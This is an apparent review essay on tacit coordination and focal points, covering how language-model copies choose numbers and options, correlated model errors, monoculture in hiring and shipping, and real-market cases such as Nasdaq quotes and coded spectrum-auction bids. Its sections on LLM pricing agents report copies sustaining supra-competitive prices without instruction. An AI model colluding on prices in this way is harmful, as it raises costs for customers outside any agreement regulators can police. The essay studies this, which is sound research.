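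When choosing a number from 1 to 30, the tuned version of Gemma 3 4B picked 17 with a probability of over 99.9%, and the tuned version of Qwen3 1.7B picked 15 with a probability of 99.3%. Two copies of either model would almost always match, but the two models would match each other less than once in a thousand attempts. The base version of OLMo 2 7B picked almost at random, so two copies of it would match about as often as expected by chance.

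The tuned models almost never chose 1 or N, and at the longest range they almost never chose a multiple of 10. Ansari notes that people also tend to avoid the ends of a range when trying to seem spontaneous. However, people often use the ends of a range and multiples of 10 as focal points. Models that avoid 1, 50 and 100 when asked for a random number may therefore choose one of them when asked to match, as the answers collected by Ballestero and colleagues suggest. Ansari's models all had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the study didn't ask them to match anyone.

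Models can also start from the middle of a range if the task gives them a reason to. In a game from *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), each player names a number from 0 to 50, and the group tries to make the sum equal a hidden target. In three sample responses, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash all explained that they wanted a number around the middle, but Gemini opened with 30 and the other two with 25. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 added that their choice left room to adjust later.

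### Choosing from a fixed list

Ballestero and colleagues used open questions partly because language models tend to favour options that appear early in a list. Aharon and colleagues instead gave more than 20 models the 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their main analysis covers seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. Each model answered every question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders.

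The score is the agreement rate multiplied by the number of options, so random choice has an expected score of 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5. The table gives the average scores when people and models tried to match. The last column shows the effect of a prompt about local culture.

| Questions | Group | Ordinary prompt | Culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | People | 1.85 | |
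| Amsterdam | Llama models | 2.24 | 2.59 |
| Amsterdam | Qwen models | 1.92 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham | People | 2.18 | |
| Nottingham | Llama models | 2.50 | 2.66 |
| Nottingham | Qwen models | 2.14 | 2.31 |

When paired within their own family, models given the ordinary prompt did about as well as people or slightly better. When Aharon and colleagues combined the answers of all seven models, people did clearly better than the models on the Nottingham questions. The models' lead is therefore much smaller than on the open questions, where copies matched more than twice as often as people.

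Part of the reason may be that a short list helps people more. On a question with five options, a score of 2.18 means an agreement rate of 44%, compared with 31% for people answering open questions. A list also prevents models from giving their usual answers unless the experimenter includes them. But the two studies used different questions, models and participants, so this comparison only suggests an explanation.

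The order of the options also complicates the results. Copies that always choose the first option coordinate perfectly if they see the same order, but no better than chance if they see different random orders. Aharon and colleagues used only three orders per question, so many pairs of answers came from the same order. If their score compares all 90 answers, a model that always chose the first of five options would score about 2.3, higher than people did in either city. Order could therefore explain much of the models' success. Shuffling the list for every answer would better separate the effect of order from that of meaning.

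Models chose by position on some questions. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, most people trying to match each other's choice picked Florida, while the models picked the first option almost every time. Some models' responses included the reasoning that another language model would probably do the same. Across the Nottingham questions, GPT-oss-120B also favoured options that were central in some way, whereas people used a wider range of cues.

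### Cultural and numerical cues

The models also failed by missing answers that people found obvious. Asked to choose among Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, most people chose Saturday night, but the models split between two answers. When the options were champagne, chocolate, money, nothing and a trophy, people overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33. The models mostly chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly below the 2.80 they scored when they weren't trying to match.

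Knowing more can make it harder for a model to match people's choices. For example, one question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People tended to see 2000 as the odd one out, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Choosing the only prime does single out one option and might work between two models, but it is unlikely to work with a partner who doesn't check which years are prime.

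The culture prompt told models that they and their partner were people from Nottingham, or Amsterdam, and should think about what someone there would like. With this prompt, nearly all the models chose Saturday night on the question about times of the week, and their score rose to 4.74. It didn't help on the question about Florida, but another prompt, to choose the option most different from the others, led the models to agree on Ontario, the only Canadian province. That raised their score to 2.86, close to people's 2.88, but most people had chosen Florida, so the models would still have failed to match them.

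A high score among models is therefore not evidence that they can coordinate with people. Aharon and colleagues tested coordination with people more directly by mixing answers from people and GPT-oss-120B in equal numbers. On the Nottingham questions, the mixed group scored 0.87 lower than people alone with the ordinary prompt and 0.49 lower with the culture prompt. Only about half of the pairs in a mixed group contain one person and one model, so the score only partly measures how well people and the model match each other.

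Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of the two GPT-oss models and found that more reasoning brought no clear improvement and sometimes made results worse. The larger model often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option anyway. With the culture prompt, extra reasoning could also lead it to rely on obscure local facts. For example, it often chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest, a local football club, won the league that year.

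### Bargaining and searching

In the Bargaining Table, models and people could more easily share a cue, which was to assign each disk to the closer player, although the players also had competing interests. Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss-120B with the recorded choices of university students. Across the games, the model and its human partner together earned 60.8 points, compared with 51.5 for two people. A program that took the model's seat and always assigned disks to the closer player earned 65.6 with a human partner. Two players who claimed everything would have lost 41.6.

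The model earned 29.1 points and its human partner 31.7, both more than when two people played together. Telling the model to maximise its own payoff didn't increase that payoff. The smaller GPT-oss-20B was a worse partner, and more reasoning again brought no clear benefit. These results show that a model can use a focal point despite a conflict of interest, though the conflict here was milder than the one rival sellers face.

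Aharon and colleagues also tested whether models could use focal points to find missing hikers. For each of 65 real incidents, a model received a map centred on where the search began and predicted where searchers had found the hiker. Prompting models to look for prominent features, such as trail junctions and shorelines, reduced the average error by only 11 metres. In the 36 incidents where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had been found at such a feature, the error fell from 2,580 to 2,410 metres.

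The improvement in those 36 cases implies that predictions in the other 29 became about 190 metres worse. GPT-5.5 needed the location where each hiker was found to sort the cases, so a search team couldn't know beforehand whether the prompt would help. The task is also only loosely related to tacit coordination, because a lost hiker may have gone to a landmark hoping searchers would look there, or may have followed a trail for other reasons.

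### Newer models

Ballestero and colleagues collected their main data in November 2025, and the main analysis by Aharon and colleagues uses models from 2024 and 2025. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including the more recent Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Two copies of the same model played each two-player game once, and both were told that their partner was the same model. A score of 0 matches the result of the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, and a score of 1 is the best possible joint result.

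Models were better at making the same choice than at making different ones, as in the earlier experiments. Several smaller models scored below −0.5 in games that rewarded different choices, but GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. In a simple game of this kind, copies can't score above 0 if both choose with the same probabilities. Luna's copies may have used their labels as Player 1 and Player 2 to take different roles, although Sinishaw and colleagues describe the copies as having nothing to tell them apart.

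Increasing the number of actions from two to ten made no clear difference to scores in the two-player games. This fits the finding that models still strongly favour certain options on longer lists, but it could also be because copies found the best outcome from the payoffs, without using the labels. In games between teams of two or three agents, moving from two actions to three lowered most scores sharply. Sinishaw and colleagues tested only the smaller models in teams, so it isn't clear whether stronger models' scores would also fall.

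Some recent models had more trouble with the Cat & Dog game, which has no natural answer. One player sees an animal and can send a free signal by turning a light on or off, and the other player then guesses the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can instead give up 5 points to reveal the animal, which guarantees a net gain of 5. Revealing is the sensible choice for strangers, because nothing about a light indicates whether "on" means cat or dog.

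In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on to mean cat. In one failed game, GPT-5.2 took the same signal to mean dog and called this the natural convention. The models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then revealed the animal only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. This gave its partner no information, so guessing would gain nothing on average.

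The same information slightly improved matching on the questions used by Ballestero and colleagues. Confidence in a shared convention may have helped there because some cities and numbers stand out, and done harm with the light because its two codes are equally arbitrary.

Newer models weren't consistently better at this game. GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the animal far less often than GPT-5.2, while more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to reveal it. The exact agreement rates from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to current models such as GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5. Greater capability alone is less likely to remove the extra difficulty of differing from a copy, because the copy reasons equally well from the same information. To differ, a model needs a role or a source of randomness that its copy doesn't share.

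## Agents built from common data or the same model

Two copies of a language model often name the same city or number, but those answers have few consequences. When firms use language models to set prices, screen job applicants or choose suppliers, this similarity could keep prices high or lead every firm to choose the same candidate. Whether it does depends on how alike the models are, and on whether their similarity still helps them coordinate when one agent can gain by choosing differently.

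### Shared mistakes and similar answers

Models often agree because they are right, so agreement on wrong answers is better evidence of a common origin. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models on about 14,000 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

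On the first leaderboard, a shared developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture by about 8. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

But random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose 75% of those who get a four-option question wrong choose the same answer, and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two unrelated solvers who both got it wrong would then agree 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 59% of the time, almost as often as the models on the second leaderboard. Comparing models with people would help to separate the effect of tempting answers from that of common origin. Ballestero and colleagues cite one such comparison by Houser and colleagues (2026), who found that language models agreed with each other more than human-resources professionals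 did when assessing CVs.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 requests with no right answer, then used software to score how similar the responses were in meaning. Identical responses score 1, and responses to unrelated requests usually score between 0.1 and 0.2. Responses from a single model averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average for two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

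Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two responses to the same request share a topic and a format, so they get high similarity scores even if their ideas differ. In their tests, 20–32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format explain only part of the effect.

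For coordination, the share of responses that give the most common answer matters more than these scores. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 85% of the responses that offered a single metaphor compared time to a river. Two such responses would therefore have at least a 72% chance of matching. But of the 12 topics they tested, time drew some of the least varied responses, and neither study collected answers from people. Kim and colleagues cite other research that collected people's answers to creative tasks and found that models' responses resembled each other much more than people's did.

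### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the Q-learning sellers in the standard market with two copies of GPT-4. Each copy set a price in each of 300 rounds, given both sellers' prices from the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous round. The instructions were to earn the highest long-run profit. They did not mention collusion, that the rival was a program, or that it was the same model.

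The experiment compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One warned the seller not to undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices rose above the competitive level with both versions, but were much higher with the first, where total profits came close to a monopolist's. Q-learning sellers need hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach such prices.

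One possible reason is that the sellers were trying to avoid price wars. Of the 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned price wars, nearly always as something to avoid. Fish and colleagues tested whether such plans affected prices by rewinding the runs, replacing a seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and letting the seller choose again. It chose a substantially higher price. This is good evidence that the written plans influence prices, but only 0.3% of the sentences mentioned price wars, so avoiding them is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The sellers also tended to follow their rival's price up and down, though their response to a price change faded over several rounds. This fits reward and punishment, but a seller that only imitated its rival would do the same.

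The main experiment paired only copies of one model, so it can't show whether a shared model was necessary for prices to stay above the competitive level. In further tests, Fish and colleagues found that prices also stayed above that level when the two firms used different pricing agents.

### Same-model and mixed markets

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) compared same-model and mixed markets more systematically. Sellers competed for 200 rounds in a four-firm version of the standard market, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. They ran on the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. In the table, "Gemini and Claude" means two sellers of each, and a run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 rounds.

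| Sellers | Profit gain | Collusion index (price) | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 0.80 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 1.33 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 1.78 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 1.03 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.68 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.32 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.30 | 3 |
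| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.30 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.11 | 5 |

Profits depended more on which models were in the market than on whether the sellers all used the same one. Four copies of Claude did well, but four copies of GPT did worse than competitive sellers, because their prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that few customers bought anything. The average profit gain was 0.40 in same-model markets and 0.31 in mixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the markets that included GPT, the two-model mixes averaged 0.66 and the same-model markets 0.58.

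The market with one seller of each model is the best evidence that variety lowers prices. Its profit gain was far below the same-model average, although the difference remained significant in only one of Lee's two main tests after correcting for multiple comparisons. This market included a GPT seller, and few markets with GPT settled, so we can't separate the effect of variety from that of one erratic seller.

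Copies of the same model coordinated on their opening prices. Sellers could charge anything from 0 to 5, and they had no list of options or price history to guide them. All 220 Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00, and all 220 Claude sellers at exactly 2.50. Matching prices did not guarantee high profits, however. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices stayed at 3.00 for good. The demand formula implies that each seller then earned about 0.034 per round, less than half the competitive profit of 0.082. A seller that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 0.54 in that round. In their notes, the sellers nevertheless described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

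Prices stayed high mainly because the Gemini and Claude sellers stopped adjusting them, and the high prices do not seem to have depended on threats of retaliation. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the round after a new undercut only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. A rival could therefore profit by charging slightly less. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, but Gemini's profit gain was 0.59 and DeepSeek's was 0.87. Lee points out that a regulator looking for the firm that led prices up would find one of the firms that gained least.

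Stronger models might behave differently, though Fish and colleagues still found high prices with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting.

Other experiments with mixed sellers also had uneven results. Lee, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of firms that choose quantities instead of prices, and found that models from different companies colluded about as much as copies of one model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairs of identical agents that valued future profit sustained high prices, and that differences between agents generally weakened collusion. A difference in model size alone did not weaken it. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, which could even strengthen collusion. Sellers can therefore be mixed in several ways, and a difference that makes one seller a leader and the other a follower may help them coordinate.

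Competition law generally prohibits collusion only when firms have made an agreement, and two firms that each rent a model and ask it to maximise profit haven't made one. The models can still raise prices without any contact between the firms. Requiring rivals to use different models would not reliably prevent this. In Lee's experiment, replacing two of four Claude sellers with Gemini sellers would have raised the profit gain from 0.79 to 0.92.

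### The same learning program, or only the same instructions

Mixing algorithms seems to lower prices more consistently among reinforcement learners. Deng and colleagues found in 2025 that high prices were less likely when a PPO seller competed with a deep Q-network seller. However, both kinds of seller usually end up near the competitive price anyway, so mixing them can't lower prices much. Q-learning sellers, which do sustain high prices with each other, were soon outcompeted when they faced one of these newer programs after training. A firm could therefore profit by abandoning Q-learning, so rivals are less likely to all keep using it.

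den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduced the market of Calvano and colleagues to two prices and found that Q-learning sellers did not systematically learn to collude. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* also questions the set-up itself. The simulated rivals use the same algorithm, with the same settings and the same list of prices, and start at the same moment. Real competitors could hardly arrive at this by accident, so the paper argues that such close synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement.

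The objection is strong against Q-learning, whose high profits mostly disappear, at least for a while, when sellers change partners. It is weaker against language models, which firms can rent ready-made and which sometimes reach high prices even when the sellers use different models. But sellers in the language-model experiments were still synchronised in some of the same ways. Lee started all the sellers together and gave them the same instructions and the same format for past prices. Real firms would write their own instructions, and Fish and colleagues showed that a few sentences in the instructions can change prices considerably.

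Agents that use the same learning method can also share its biases. Suppose an aggressive trade gains 3 or loses 1 with equal probability, while a cautious trade always gains 0.8. The aggressive trade is better on average, but a program that abandons it after the first loss will eventually trade cautiously. If every trader uses such a program, they will all become cautious, and each may earn more than it would in a competitive market. This can happen without any trader threatening or even noticing the others. Dou, Goldstein and Ji attribute some of the high profits of simulated trading programs to similar shared learning biases. Fish and colleagues cite this work as showing that speculators who trade with Q-learning can sustain profits above the competitive level.

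A bias has this effect only if it reduces competition. A shared tendency to trade too aggressively would lower everyone's profits, just as the GPT sellers' shared tendency to drift upwards lowered theirs.

Agents with a common origin may not behave more uniformly. Ballestero and colleagues report that Imas and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that AI-mediated negotiations were more alike than negotiations between people. Buyers and sellers have opposing interests, so their agents start with different goals even if they run on the same model. Evidence that copies of a model answer identical questions in the same way is therefore a poor guide to how they will behave when each serves a different person.

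### Failing together

Agents can fail in the same way without trying to coordinate. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents built on similar models are all vulnerable to the same inputs. A second agent then offers less protection than it appears to. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it would have made the same ones.

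How to prevent shared failures depends on what the agents have in common. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) considers several firms that each need a model to decide whom to accept, but share one set of training data. Some mistakes come from the data. Suppose one qualified applicant in a thousand belongs to an unusual group, and the training data contain 1,000 random applicants. The chance that the data include nobody from that group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, in which case all the models may reject its members. If five firms each had their own data set of this size, the chance that all five sets would miss the group would be 0.37⁵, or about 0.7%.

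Other mistakes come from random choices during training. If a model wrongly rejects an applicant in 20% of training runs on the same data, five separately trained models would all do so only 0.03% of the time. Cohen and colleagues therefore distinguish a shared model from shared data. Retraining with new random numbers can help firms that share a model, but it can't supply information missing from the data.

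The hiring example of Ballestero and colleagues, in which two firms together hire half of all job seekers, lets us calculate the harm from shared mistakes. Half of the job seekers are productive. A CV gives each person a score of 1 if they are productive and 0 if they are not, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A letter gives a second score of the same kind, with separate noise.

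If both firms read CVs, they want the same people and together hire everyone who scores above 0.5. A productive person has a 69% chance of passing this threshold, and an unproductive person has a 31% chance. If one firm reads CVs and the other reads letters, each person has two chances to be hired, so the firms have to raise their thresholds to about 1.05 to avoid hiring too many people. A productive person then has a 73% chance of passing at least one threshold, and an unproductive person has a 27% chance. Out of 1,000 job seekers, 500 get jobs either way, but the number of productive hires rises from 346 to 364 when the firms read different documents.

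### Is monoculture worse than variety?

The example also complicates a common objection to shared algorithms, that someone rejected by one firm will be rejected by all of them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) replies that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how many algorithms firms use. With three candidates and two firms that each hire one person, one candidate is left out. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one in three chance of being left out, whether or not the firms share a ranking. And a firm that shares its rival's ranking may still hire the rival's second choice, because the first choice is no longer available.

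Kim and colleagues first simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model, with no limit on how many firms could interview the same person. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, and if all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none.

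They then gave each firm a single job to fill and let applicants choose between offers. In this setup, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the top-ranked applicants received more offers. The firms did worst with one shared model, hiring fewer of the best applicants. The firms did best when each used a recent model from a different company, even though recent models make similar mistakes, so accuracy can matter more to firms than variety.

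Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether a shared algorithm gives people too little control over their prospects, or makes the system too easy to game. They find that these considerations can count either for or against a shared algorithm. They take more seriously the concern that a shared algorithm loses information, since several different algorithms together can make better decisions than any one of them. But they argue that a single algorithm could combine the different algorithms and do at least as well.

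In the hiring example, if both firms used one program that averaged the CV and letter scores, about 76% of their recruits would be productive, compared with 73% when the firms read different documents. The harm therefore comes from ignoring half of the evidence, not from sharing an algorithm. But the example assumes that each program can examine only one source, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that combining many firms' algorithms may not be practical.

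Their reply to the exclusion objection is convincing for hiring, where the number of places is roughly fixed. It is weaker where rejecting one applicant does not open a place for another. If every bank used the same faulty test of creditworthiness, the people it wrongly rejected might get no loan at all, and the banks need not lend the money to anyone else. The reply also does not apply to collusion, which harms customers rather than rejected applicants.

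### When everyone chooses the same supplier

Crowding is a different problem, because an option that is good for one agent can be bad when fifty choose it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated 50 firms that used language models to choose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. When the firms used GPT models, 34 to 38 of the 50 chose the same company on the first day. Claude and Gemini models also chose that company most often on the first day.

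The models may have made the same choice because it was sensible, not because of a shared arbitrary bias. In one simulated market, one carrier combined a low price with high reliability, and a simple scoring formula also sent most firms to that carrier. The most popular carrier changed when the experimenters drew a new set of carriers.

The rules of the market then spread the firms out. At an average of 16 tons each, 38 loads came to about 608 tons, but the largest carrier could take only 70 tons a day. Each firm therefore ranked three carriers, and its load went to the first with room. Carriers also raised their prices when they had to turn work away. By the study's formula, a carrier with room for 70 tons and requests for 608 would raise its price by about 77% overnight, up to a fixed ceiling. Firms responded by trying cheaper new carriers, which gave those carriers a chance to earn their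 first customer ratings.

The length of the list also mattered. A short list helps agents converge only if they all have the same one, as two people do when they try to name the same number. Here, each firm saw its own random selection of carriers. Any given carrier appears on only 15% of three-carrier lists, so most firms with those lists can't choose the favourite, but it appears on 75% of 15-carrier lists. Crowding rose steeply for two of the three model families as the lists grew from 10 to 15 carriers, while Claude's choices stayed about equally spread out at every length.

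Ezaki and colleagues also tested ways to reduce crowding. Neither dividing the firms among the three model families nor shuffling the lists had a clear effect, but showing how much capacity each carrier had left that day reduced concentration by a third and doubled the firms' surplus. Different models still tend to favour the same attractive carrier, while capacity information gives even identical models a reason to choose another. The simulation had no human firms for comparison. It also can't show how much harm crowding would do if the favourite really was better, because a carrier's reliability affected its ratings but never whether a delivery succeeded.

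## Evidence from real markets

When rivals in a real market all charge a high price, the explanation is usually one of four. A change in costs or demand may have affected all of them, they may have talked to each other, they may use the same software or data, or they may have learned to coordinate on their own. In a laboratory market, the experimenter fixes the costs, blocks messages and knows what software each seller runs. Researchers who work with market records have none of these controls, so they look for events that make some explanations less plausible, such as a new rule about which prices traders may quote.

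### The prices that Nasdaq dealers avoided

In the early 1990s, dealers on the US stock market Nasdaq quoted most active stocks in eighths of a dollar, a tick size of 12.5 cents. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 of these stocks. For 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8). This kept the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost at least $250 to the spread, compared with $125 at a one-tick spread.

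Similar stocks on other exchanges traded at every eighth, and differences in trading activity didn't explain the pattern, so Christie and Schultz asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding. Newspapers reported the finding in late May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began to use odd eighths, and spreads in the three stocks fell by nearly half. A change in costs is unlikely to have affected these stocks on the same day as the bad publicity.

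There were other objections to the charge of collusion. Traders in many markets prefer round fractions because these speed up negotiation, although Christie and Schultz argued that this couldn't account for their results. Brokers also often sent orders to a favoured dealer, who only had to match the best quote in the market, so a dealer that offered a better price gained few extra customers.

A small extension of the earlier market with two sellers shows how common such arrangements would have to be. Suppose n dealers with no costs share the customers equally at a price of two ticks, and a fraction f of customers always stay with their usual dealer. A dealer that cuts its price to one tick halves its profit per trade, while its share of customers rises from 1/n to f/n + (1 − f). The cut doesn't pay if

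f ≥ (n − 2)/(n − 1).

Dealers could keep spreads wide without any threat of punishment if enough customers stayed with their usual dealer. The minimum share rises with the number of dealers, from 89% with ten to about 95% with 20.

One possible explanation for why dealers settled on even eighths comes from Kandel and Marx (1997), who modelled dealers competing on a price grid with several equilibria. As Cartea and colleagues describe the model, even eighths act as a focal point that selects one of these equilibria. Even eighths suit this role because they are the quarters and halves that people already use, and because every dealer can see when another breaks the pattern. Dealers who follow the rule in effect double their tick size.

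The dealers may have relied on pressure from one another as well as on the focal point. In 1996, the US Department of Justice sued 24 Nasdaq firms, alleging that traders had enforced the convention partly by telephoning dealers who narrowed their spreads. The firms settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to let monitors listen to some of their traders' calls. If the allegation was right, dealers used the even eighths to choose their prices, but pressure from other dealers helped keep them to those prices. The Nasdaq case is therefore better evidence for focal points than for coordination without communication.

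In 1997, regulators began requiring dealers to display customers' orders that improved on the dealers' own quotes, which let outsiders undercut them. The tick size fell to a sixteenth of a dollar that year and to one cent by 2001. Cartea and colleagues call the finding about odd eighths a strong force behind the switch to decimal prices. Spreads narrowed, but the display rules, the smaller ticks and the lawsuit came so close together that we can't tell from the decline how much the tick size mattered.

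### Testing tick sizes directly

A later trial gives a cleaner comparison. From 2016 to 2018, the US Securities and Exchange Commission raised the tick size from one cent to five for some small companies' stocks and left it unchanged for others. *Tick Sizes and Market Quality* (Barardehi, Dixon and colleagues, 2022) found that the effect of the larger tick depended on how wide the spread had been before the trial.

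| Spread before the trial | Change in spread with the larger tick |
|---|---|
| Up to 8 cents | about 3 cents wider |
| 8 to 15 cents | little change |
| More than 15 cents | about 4 cents narrower |

Coordination isn't needed to explain the increase for stocks with narrow spreads, because a stock with a five-cent tick can't have a two-cent spread. The decrease for stocks with wide spreads is more surprising. Barardehi and colleagues suggest that a one-cent tick lets traders jump ahead of others by offering a trivially better price, which discourages everyone from displaying good offers. A larger tick makes jumping ahead more expensive.

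This complicates the argument that a coarse grid helps sellers by making undercutting costly, because protection from tiny price cuts can also make traders more willing to offer good prices. The trial shows that a larger tick can move prices in either direction for reasons unrelated to collusion, but it doesn't show whether anyone colluded.

Exchanges have also competed over tick sizes. In 2009, new European trading venues allowed smaller price steps than the main exchanges. *Tick Size Wars* (Foley, Meling and Ødegaard, 2023) reports that these venues immediately took business from the main exchanges and that trading costs fell. The benefits were largest in stocks whose spreads the old tick size had kept wide, where traders used the smaller steps to undercut each other.

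### Credit-card ceilings as targets

In the 1980s, many US states capped credit-card interest rates, often at 18%. *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion* (Knittel and Stango, 2003) studied whether banks used these ceilings to coordinate.

A bank that charged exactly 18% might have had high costs and preferred to charge, say, 20%, in which case the ceiling lowered its rate. Or it might have had low costs and charged 18% because it expected its rivals to do the same, in which case the ceiling raised its rate above the 16% or so that competition might have produced.

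Knittel and Stango used a statistical model to separate banks that tacitly colluded at the ceiling from banks that charged it because their costs were high. They concluded that tacit collusion at the ceilings was common in the early 1980s but became harder to sustain as banks began to compete nationally. This conclusion depends on how well the model predicts what each bank would have charged without a ceiling. If the model omits a cost that many banks shared, it will misclassify some high-cost banks as colluding.

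Another possible explanation is that people who don't expect to borrow on a card may pay little attention to its interest rate, so a bank gains few customers by cutting it. Rates could then stay at 18% even if banks didn't fear retaliation. This might also explain why Engelmann and Müller found no focal-point effect in their laboratory markets, where sellers may have been more tempted to undercut than card issuers were.

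### Messages in the last digits of a bid

In US spectrum auctions, having many possible bids helped firms coordinate because they could send messages in the spare digits. The Federal Communications Commission sold many radio licences at once over a series of rounds. Bidders could see each other's bids, and bidding stayed open on every licence until nobody wanted to raise a bid on any of them.

In an auction that began in 1996, the telephone companies US West and McLeod were competing for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. US West then bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences in Iowa. McLeod had been the highest bidder for both, and US West had shown no interest in them before. Most bids were in whole thousands of dollars, so the last three digits were easy to notice. McLeod stopped bidding for Rochester and won back the Iowa licences at higher prices.

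*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 2002) found that only a few bidders regularly used coded or retaliatory bids. Those bidders won more than 40% of the spectrum for sale and paid significantly less for it. The signals may have kept their prices down, but firms that were already strong in certain regions may have faced less competition there anyway.

The Commission later made bidders choose from a short menu of set increments. Three freely chosen digits can encode 1,000 different messages, enough to identify any of the 493 local markets in that auction, while a menu of nine amounts can encode only nine. The coarser action space made coded bids impractical, but a firm could still retaliate by raising the price of a licence its rival wanted.

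The US West case shows that a rule against talking may not stop agents from communicating if their choices are precise enough to carry a message. Because US West's bids were close to explicit communication, the case doesn't show that a long list of options helps agents coordinate when they send no messages.

### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied its effect on margins, the difference between a station's price and its wholesale cost. German stations have to report their price changes, so detailed price data were available, but there was no record of which stations had bought the software. Assad and colleagues inferred which ones had from sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals.

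According to Frick's summary, margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors also adopted the software, but did not change significantly when a station adopted it alone. This comparison is the study's main strength, because a station that adopted the software alone should also have benefited if the software raised margins simply by predicting demand better.

Stations don't adopt software at random, however. A station might buy it when it expects local competition to weaken, and margins would then have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict adoption at each station, because headquarters is less likely to respond to conditions around a single station. The method could still mislead if brands changed other parts of their pricing policy when they introduced the software.

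According to Frick, margins took a couple of years to rise, and stations changed their prices about once an hour on average. That is about 17,500 rounds in two years, whereas the Q-learning sellers of Calvano and colleagues needed 850,000. The stations' software is therefore unlikely to have learned from scratch in the same way.

The programs may have trained on past data first, or they may not have learned to coordinate at all. If a program matches any nearby price cut within minutes, a rival that cuts its price gains almost no customers and has little reason to try again, even though no program has learned a punishment strategy. Assad and colleagues couldn't inspect the programs, so they couldn't distinguish such a fixed rule from learned coordination. Rival stations may also have bought their software from the same supplier.

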